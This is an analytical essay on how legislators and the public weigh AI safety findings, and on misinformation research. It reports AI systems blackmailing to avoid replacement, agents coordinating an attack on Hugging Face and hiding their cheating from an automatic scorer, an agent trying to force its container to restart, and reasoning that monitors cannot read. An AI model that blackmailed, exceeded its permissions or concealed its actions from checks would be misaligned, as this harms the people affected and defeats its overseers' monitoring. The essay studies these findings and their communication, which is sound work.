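Legislators and officials see the same headlines as everyone else, but they can also call researchers to testify and ask government scientists for advice. Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes them better at telling true AI safety findings from false ones. The evidence on how they judge such findings consists of scattered public remarks, a few hearings, campaigners' accounts of private briefings, and experiments, mostly on other subjects, on how policymakers use research.

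### David Sacks on the blackmail study

In 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, wrote of Anthropic's study that it was "easy to steer AI models in a certain direction" to get a headline. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, criticized scheming research, and Sacks took the paper to show that scheming tests used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes both remarks.

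On 26 March 2026, Reuters reported that Sacks was leaving that post to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council's members are volunteer experts from outside the federal government (Taylor, *White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026). Sacks was therefore an outside adviser when he called the blackmail study "irresponsible" in the television interview that Fox Business reported.

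In that interview, he said the researchers had rewritten the prompt more than 200 times until the model did what they wanted. He argued that they had put the model in a position where blackmail was "the only logical result", so it was following instructions and not scheming. He added that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

Sacks is right about the rewriting, though he gave no source for the number. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that if the model planned to email the chief executive, for example, the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept ruling out options until the harmful one looked best. Lynch said he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks, which supports some of what Sacks said about headlines.

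The researchers rewrote the scenario to find a situation that would produce blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in nearly all its runs of the finished version. Because the model did this so consistently, the rewriting doesn't undermine the result, as it would if the researchers had tried 200 prompts and reported the one that happened to produce a threat.

The models could have accepted being replaced, so blackmail was not the only logical result. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone in the same scenario. The claim that the models were following instructions is even weaker. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) contrasts Anthropic's study with an earlier one in which researchers told models to pursue their goal at all costs. Anthropic gave no such order, and in some versions it gave the model no explicit goal. Claude Opus 4 also sometimes used the affair as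 leverage after the researchers had told it not to.

A better version of Sacks's argument is that the prompt led Claude towards blackmail without telling it to do anything. This would be true if Claude was continuing a dramatic story, as Anthropic's own researchers later suggested.

If Sacks meant scheming in general, he was wrong that nobody had seen "this behavior" outside tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 698 incidents from ordinary use, the last of them in March 2026, the month Sacks became co-chair, so people had posted nearly all of them before he spoke. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the six months covered, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so greater public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

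If he meant blackmail alone, he may have been right. In their summary, Shaffer Shane and colleagues list worrying behaviours that include lying to users and getting round safeguards, but not blackmail. The agent that published an attack on a matplotlib volunteer was trying to pressure him, but it didn't threaten to reveal a secret unless he gave in. The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to classify, because the agents attacked a real company while taking a test.

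Sacks thought Anthropic's researchers had forced the behaviour to get publicity, and that it had little bearing on the real world. He never said that Anthropic had made up its results, and he might well have answered correctly on a questionnaire that asked only whether the tests took place.

He left out an important part of the British paper. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that their criticisms did not apply to every study and that they wanted more rigorous methods because the risks deserved to be taken seriously. They also praised one 2024 experiment for its strong control condition.

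On the same programme, Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, erred in the other direction. She said that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", but Anthropic's researchers had given the models access to the emails. A viewer who knew this could reasonably have rejected Atkins's account, but would have been wrong to reject the study too.

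### Ted Lieu on the "kamikaze" agents

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a computer science degree, wrote in a social media post that the agents in the Hugging Face attack "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". Higgins, who quotes the post, called this a panicked interpretation that went far beyond reality, but the investigators' report supports more of Lieu's description than Higgins acknowledges.

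The agents had more than one leader, but Greenblatt describes no vote or other collective choice. The agent that founded the message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it. But it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. An analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol identified eleven of those, including an agent that took on the role after finding a way to run its own commands on the company's servers.

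The word "kamikaze" also has some basis. Some agents deliberately crashed the program they were meant to break into, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn from the result. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and agents used the word "sacrifice" in their reasoning. In another experiment, an agent tried to force its own container (the sealed environment it worked in) to restart. It never reported back, and the others warned one another not to try it again.

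The comparison is still misleading, because a kamikaze pilot dies attacking an enemy. These agents were mostly trying to learn about the scorer and their own test environment, and they risked failing a task or losing the rest of a run. Someone who read Lieu's post might reasonably think he had invented the whole episode, but the post was a distorted summary of real events.

Lieu was more careful in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), dated 14 August, where he wrote that the model was not malicious and "was just trying to finish its homework". He also repeated OpenAI's explanation that the model had been looking for the answer key. Twelve days later, the investigators found that explanation mostly wrong. His claim that advanced models "will stop at nothing" to complete a task was too sweeping. Greenblatt quotes the reasoning of one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided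 to stay out of it. Other agents put their own tasks at risk to help the group.

### Why public statements say little about private belief

Lieu had a bill to promote, the AI Kill Switch Act, which he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced in July. It would require leading AI companies to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so if a model posed a catastrophic risk. On 6 August, Lieu said in a television interview that the attacks made it urgent to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Sacks has argued against heavy regulation of AI, so he had a political reason to criticise a study that others could use to justify such regulation.

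Both men may have been sincere. But politicians look for evidence that supports what they already want to do, and they would often say the same thing whether they were certain of a finding or only thought it plausible. As a hypothetical example, suppose a legislator who wants an AI bill would cite an alarming finding 90% of the time if she believed it and 60% of the time if she were unsure. If an observer initially put the chance that she believed it at 50%, hearing her cite it should raise that estimate only to 60%. The same reasoning applies to an opponent of regulation who criticises the finding.

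Politicians can use opinion polls in the same way. Lieu's article cites 86% support among voters for requiring companies to keep a kill switch, the same figure AIPI got with its one-sided statement about an "off switch".

A bill is also uncertain evidence of what policymakers believe, though proposing one takes more effort than making a remark. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several proposals, including one from Senator Mark Warner to create independent bodies that would vet companies selling AI agents. The sponsors evidently took the break-in seriously enough to use it to support their proposals, but some may have wanted such rules anyway.

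### Hearings

On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) does not mention any senator asking whether the hack really happened. The chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why companies should not pay for the damage their systems cause. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, worried that many similar incidents might never become public, which is the opposite of suspecting that companies invent them.

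Several senators disagreed about what to do. Joni Ernst opposed a pause because she did not expect China to pause, but she also wanted stronger safeguards. That would be odd if she thought the episode was a publicity stunt. Gary Peters shared her concern about China, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

Senator Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a way people could no longer clearly understand. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He explained that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully follow. According to Liu, the next question was how anyone could monitor or regulate such systems. A sceptic might first have asked how much of the reasoning was unreadable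 and how often this happened.

This doesn't show that the senators were gullible, because they had invited Hobbhahn as an expert and a hearing gives each member only a few minutes. The subcommittee had also chosen a title for the hearing that took the danger for granted, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. A hearing like this shows what senators are willing to discuss in public after experts have vouched for a finding, but not how they would react to the same claim if they saw it on social media.

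Details can also change before they reach policymakers. Liu writes that METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, whereas METR's published report refers to tens of thousands. Liu also writes that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, but does not mention that they were mainly trying to hide it from an automatic scorer. A legislator who relied on Liu's summary could conclude that the agents had set out to deceive their human supervisors.

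Other discussions among legislators have had little to do with research findings. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where members worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about AI-made pornographic images of real people. One member feared that a model might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral.

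British ministers can get a second opinion from within government, because the AI Security Institute both tests models and criticises other people's tests. In the European Union, the quality of such tests is now a regulatory matter, because the code of practice for the AI Act requires developers to carry out "state-of-the-art model evaluations". Transformer quotes a January 2024 warning from Apollo Research that evaluations could not yet withstand the scrutiny they would face if a company challenged a decision in court. A regulator who doubts an evaluation may therefore be asking whether a court would accept it.

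### Private briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, reports briefing more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year. It also built a coalition of over 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and it takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

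These figures show that many lawmakers will listen to warnings about AI and some will publicly endorse them. But the figures come from an organisation describing its own success, and lawmakers who already worry about AI are probably more likely to accept a meeting. Joining the coalition also requires a view about future systems, and a lawmaker could hold that view while doubting the blackmail tests.

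Policymakers have some reason to be wary of what they see in briefings. Harry Mayne, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Transformer that people in AI safety often talk about showing policymakers "scary demos" to win funding. He considered this a valid tactic, but wanted people to keep it separate from scientific measurement. A lawmaker who sees only the demonstration can't tell how many milder results the researchers left out.

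### Experiments on how policymakers use research

Experiments avoid some of the problems with public statements, because researchers can ask officials for their views in private and randomly assign who receives which information. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, especially those with larger samples, and changed their beliefs after seeing them. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

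The result is encouraging for anyone who wants officials to pay attention to evidence, but a reminder letter is cheap, easy to understand and likely to bring in money. An AI safety finding usually describes a problem without offering a simple remedy, and officials may have to trust a company that sells AI. The mayors' preference for large samples might make them take 100 runs of a blackmail test more seriously than a single anecdote, but repeating one script doesn't make it more realistic.

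In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers, practitioners and researchers changed their estimates of what development programmes achieve when they saw new results. People were biased towards good news, changing their estimates more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

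If the same biases apply to AI, a reassuring test would affect officials' beliefs more than an alarming one. Officials might also read too much into small tests, such as the 20 runs per model in the simulated AI laboratory. The first bias is harder to apply to AI, because people disagree about what counts as good news. An alarming result is unwelcome to an official who hopes AI will bring growth, but it may be useful to one trying to pass a kill switch bill.

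For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some received a story about AI, while others received expert information. The researchers measured how much the legislators engaged with the material, for example by clicking on links. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information.

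This suggests that a vivid case such as the Hugging Face attack could get legislators' attention as effectively as a technical report. However, a legislator or an aide may open a link out of curiosity or disbelief, so clicks don't measure whether anyone believed the email. An invented story might have attracted as many clicks as a true one.

Even officials who accept a finding may not act on it. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) reviews evidence that policymakers often have inaccurate beliefs about what policies achieve and often fail to adopt policies with strong experimental support. The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways, to measure how much each feature matters to them. The paper argues that policymakers weigh several aims, so they may choose a policy with weaker evidence because it does better on something else they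 value. Peters and Ernst weighed aims in this way when they raised competition with China. A vote against an AI safety bill is therefore poor evidence that a legislator thinks the research behind it is false.

These experiments tested how officials respond to research, but not whether they can recognise an invented study. A mayor who changes his mind after every report would look open to evidence in such an experiment, even if he would have believed a fabricated report just as readily.

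## What makes a true finding more believable

Making true reports about AI more believable without doing the same for false ones is much harder than increasing belief in all reports, which is easy. Most of the usual remedies have been tested only on political or health news.

### What each mistake costs

People who dismiss a true finding put off precautions it would have justified. A company whose managers think the blackmail tests were made up might let an AI agent send emails unchecked. Belief in a false finding may direct money and political attention to the wrong problem. Correcting it can then make later warnings harder to believe. For example, someone who remembers the false drone story may dismiss the server-room result.

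How sure someone needs to be before acting depends on the size of these costs. If p is the probability that a warning is true, acting on it is worthwhile when

p × (loss from ignoring a true warning) > (1 − p) × (cost of acting on a false one)

A person can sensibly act on a finding they think is probably false. If they give it a 10% chance of being true, the possible loss must be more than nine times the burden of the precaution. A precaution that takes little effort, such as having a person approve an agent's outgoing emails, could easily meet this condition, while a more burdensome one would need better evidence.

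Officials who issue volcano warnings face the same choice. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean with the failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand. People later judged the evacuation justified even though the feared eruption did not follow, while the failures to warn drew lasting criticism. The comparison suggests that the public forgives a false alarm more readily than a missed disaster, but it rests on a handful of famous cases.

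Critics of AI warnings worry more that people will believe the warnings too readily. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for discussion of the harms AI already causes.

### False alarms and later warnings

Much of the evidence on whether false alarms weaken later warnings comes from American tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the study found strong statistical evidence that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the recent local ratio was higher.

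Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found instead, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether residents of the south-eastern United States took protective action. Residents' estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the real figure, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely, not less, to take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter counted real casualties, which matter more than what people tell a researcher. But areas with many false alarms may also differ in housing or in the age of their residents, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences its makers measured. Experiments with drivers have also had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision alarms that were often false, and others in which the false-alarm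 rate made little difference.

People can easily mistake a laboratory finding about AI for a forecast, like a tornado warning, which covers the next hour or so and is soon proved right or wrong. David Sacks did this when he objected that, a year later, nobody had seen the blackmail behaviour "in the wild". The eruption study argues that people stop responding mainly when they take alerts for yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire services do with fire-danger ratings. If that is right, a headline implying that chatbots will soon start blackmailing their users will look more like a false alarm with each month that they don't.

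### General warnings

One remedy is to warn people about misinformation. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested six ways of doing this on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024). Each participant in a treatment group saw two Facebook-style posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a scale from 1 to 4. The table shows how the American groups' ratings differed from those of a control group.

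| What participants saw | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks that focused on the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
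| The same, adding that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Only the two kinds of fact-check made people better at telling true claims from false ones, and only in the United States. In Poland, four of the six treatments lowered belief in true claims, and plain news coverage of misinformation made people worse at telling true from false. Most of the effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from chance.

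Because most of the news people see is true, the harm from a small drop in belief in true claims can outweigh the benefit of a similar drop in belief in false ones. Suppose an American reads ten claims, nine of them true, after seeing the plain news coverage. On the figures above, ratings of the nine true claims would fall by about 1.1 points in total, and the rating of the false one by only 0.14. All the effects had disappeared when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later. One warning therefore probably does no lasting harm, though people who see such warnings every week may not fully recover from one before they see the next.

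Other experiments suggest that vague warnings can reduce trust in accurate information. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, a banner about the reputation of sources lowered trust in accurate search results from 2.72 to 2.47. By analogy, a journalist who opens an article with a general caution about AI hype may make readers doubt the true finding that follows. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI safety findings. A warning about one specific false story might work better, as the American fact-checks did.

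### Training people to spot misinformation

Training requires more of people than a warning does. In the online game *Bad News*, players pretend to spread misinformation and learn six common tricks, such as impersonating someone or inventing a conspiracy. The designers compare this to vaccination because players see a weakened dose of misinformation before they encounter the real thing. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19.

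Early studies of these games mostly reported that players became less likely to believe false news. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these studies to separate discernment from bias. They measured discernment as the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their measure of bias runs from −1, for someone who calls everything true, to +1, for someone who calls everything false. The table gives some of their results.

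| Group | Discernment, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 96 players of *Bad News* | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| 102 players of *Tetris*, for comparison | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| 58 players of *Bad News* in another study | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| 13,564 online players of *Bad News* | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| 151 players of *Go Viral!* | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
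| 235 people in the comparison group for *Go Viral!* | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

In the two smaller *Bad News* studies, players became more doubtful but hardly better at telling true news from false. Players in the large online sample did get slightly better at this, but the two true items they rated were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen. They already rated these 6.1 out of 7 for reliability on average, and a game was unlikely to make them doubt news they had heard so often. The *Go Viral!* players improved by about as much as people who had not played it.

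Some of the games' developers have answered with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found both games and videos improved discernment without making people more doubtful overall.

This does not settle the matter, because the 33 experiments are not independent. Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that they all come from the same extended research group, so any flaw they share would carry over into the total. For example, if the false items were unrealistically easy to recognise, training could improve scores without helping people much outside the laboratory.

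An unbalanced test could also exaggerate the harm. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, raises the possibility that the added doubt comes partly from study design. The study of 96 *Bad News* players had them rate 18 false items and only three true ones, so anyone who noticed the imbalance had good reason to answer "false" more often.

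Newer experiments haven't resolved the dispute. An earlier Indian study found a clear gain in discernment from *Bad News*, but everyone in it saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines but reversed the order of the sets for half of them. Neither discernment nor bias clearly changed.

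The most promising addition to inoculation games is practice with feedback, in which people judge items and then learn whether they were right. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) tested this because other researchers had found that the games could reduce belief in real news. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of one experiment with 2,558 people, those who played *Bad News* and did the exercises became slightly more discerning, by 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played did not. Those who did the exercises also shifted towards doubt about half as much, by 0.16 standard deviations compared with 0.35.

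These benefits are small, and it isn't clear that they would carry over to AI. The games teach players to distrust emotional language and stories of hidden plots, and a true report that AI agents secretly organised an attack on another company contains both. People already tend to doubt true news more than they believe false news, so Pfänder and Altay see more room to improve people's acceptance of true reports than their rejection of false ones.

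### Stating uncertainty

Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports the results. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain those facts were. People noticed the uncertainty, and the small drop in their trust in the numbers and in the source came mostly when the uncertainty was given in words rather than figures.

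The search experiment similarly found that Google's notice that results are changing quickly, which it tested alongside the banner about the reputation of sources, had no effect on trust. Telling readers that information may change therefore seems to reduce trust less than telling them that its source may be unreliable.

These results show that admitting uncertainty reduces trust very little, but they don't show that it helps people tell true findings from false ones. Someone who invents a finding can invent a margin of error as well. A numerical range can also leave out the larger uncertainty. If a model blackmails in 96 of 100 runs, a standard calculation puts its true rate on that script between about 90% and 99%. That range covers only chance variation between runs. Researchers have to state the greater uncertainty, about how the model behaves in ordinary use, in words, even if words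 reduce trust slightly more than numbers do.

### Independent checks and live demonstrations

In theory, independent confirmation is more likely to help people tell true findings from false ones, because it is harder to obtain for a false finding. In the earlier worked example, three independent reports were enough to make the strange claim probable, and Madsen and colleagues found that people trust a source more when others agree with it. But unlike news readers, the participants did not have to work out for themselves which sources were independent.

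Open data and published code should make a true finding more believable, because they make false claims easier to catch. But this argument is theoretical and assumes that readers know what publishing code involves. Many people will never look at the code, and would benefit only if someone they trust checks it and tells them the result.

A live demonstration lets people watch the behaviour without reading code. CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* recreates Anthropic's blackmail test for visitors, who press a button and follow the model's reasoning. CivAI says the demonstration confirms Anthropic's findings.

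It also states the test's limits and reports that two newer Claude models do not blackmail, but write in their reasoning that they are being tested. But its summary that nearly all the tested models resort to blackmail leaves out the large differences between them.

The demonstration is good evidence against the belief that Anthropic made up the models' behaviour. It doesn't address the complaint that the test forced that behaviour, because CivAI uses essentially the same test. Visitors also can't learn from one run how often the behaviour occurs. And a visitor who can't inspect the software can't tell whether a model is writing the text live or the page is playing back a script, so a fraudster could build an equally convincing demonstration. The demonstration would be more informative if visitors could change the story, for example by removing the threat of replacement, and see whether the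 blackmail stopped.

### Wording and choice of message

Critics often blame human-sounding language for misleading the public about AI. Anil Seth made this complaint about Dwarkesh Patel's account of agents that "died trying". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes people's views in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the readers got a version with human-sounding wording. For example, they read that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other half read "the mechanisms behind them".

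The researchers compared opinions before and after reading on 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm and whether humans might lose control of AI. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they became less confident in safety testing. Views can shift in a single sitting, and what the articles said seems to have mattered more than their style.

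Replacing "the AI schemed" with "the model produced a plan" probably won't lead many more readers to believe a news story, though the plainer wording may still be worth using for accuracy. Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could add up over years of reading. They did not test reports of particular incidents, where a word such as "wanted" might matter more.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examined the objection in the *Nature* editorial. It reports three experiments, run at the University of Zurich, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

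The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. People rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, but not in the third. In the third experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

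This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't crowd out other worries in the short term, but it doesn't show whether they distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the effects on political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention are still an open question. A change in opinion is also a poor measure of success for anyone who cares about accuracy. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, but invented alarming headlines might have shifted opinions just as much.

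Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk less about catastrophe, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their own experience. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which messages in each set were most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst.

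This method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked theme could still persuade people. It also measured what people found compelling, not what they believed. The paper advises campaigners to use vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", even though it acknowledges that such stories lead people to overestimate how often the harm occurs. Changing the subject to jobs also does not make the blackmail tests more believable. Communicators could learn from this research to connect a finding to something familiar. For example, many people work in offices where an AI system may soon read their email, which is an easier starting point than the end of the world.

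A pilot by Noah Wilson, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, had a more encouraging result, but the evidence is weak. He had 100 people each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79% said they had become more concerned. Twenty of the readers were his friends and family, who knew what he hoped to find. Everyone read something alarming, so there was no control group, and participants reported how much their own views had changed instead of answering the same question before and after. The four texts did not differ significantly in their effects. Wilson also cites an effect size of 0.228 as a sign of moderate impact, but that statistic measures how much the texts' effects differed from one another, not how much the texts changed readers' minds.

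### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a news site runs the headline "AI blackmails boss to stop him switching it off". An editor could replace it with two sentences:

In a 2025 test, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 play an email assistant at a fictional company. The model threatened to expose an executive's affair in 96 of 100 runs of a script that left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. CivAI, an outside group, has reproduced this kind of behaviour in a similar set-up, but the test does not show how often AI would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

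Of the decisions in this rewrite, leaving out a general caution about hype or fake news has the best experimental support. Hoes and colleagues and the search experiment both found that such cautions can lower belief in true information.

Van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty reduces trust only slightly, which gives some support for closing with the admission that the test doesn't give a rate for ordinary use. However, they studied uncertain numbers, not whether a laboratory result applies elsewhere. The admission may also keep the finding from looking like a failed forecast later, but that idea comes from research on natural hazards.

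The reason for naming CivAI comes mainly from the theory of independent sources, and the word "similar" is there because repeating the same scenario is only a partial check. The verb "threatened" makes the model sound somewhat human, but Hou and colleagues' evidence suggests this probably matters little. The description of the company as fictional and the number of runs are included for accuracy. Nobody has shown that either makes readers more likely to believe the report, and "fictional" could make some doubt the result.

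To find out whether the rewrite improves discernment, researchers would have to rewrite foils in the same way. Suppose 50% of readers accept true findings and 40% accept foils when both appear as sensational headlines, and these figures rise to 70% and 60% for the longer versions. Belief in the true findings would rise by 20 points, but discernment (d') would rise only from 0.25 to 0.27, because readers would have become more trusting of true findings and foils alike.

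That outcome is quite possible, because someone who invents a finding can copy the format. The false drone story could have said that the drone attacked its operator in 14 of 20 simulated missions, that a university had repeated the test, and that the result did not show how drones behave in combat. A reader could expose this version only by looking for the university's report and finding none.
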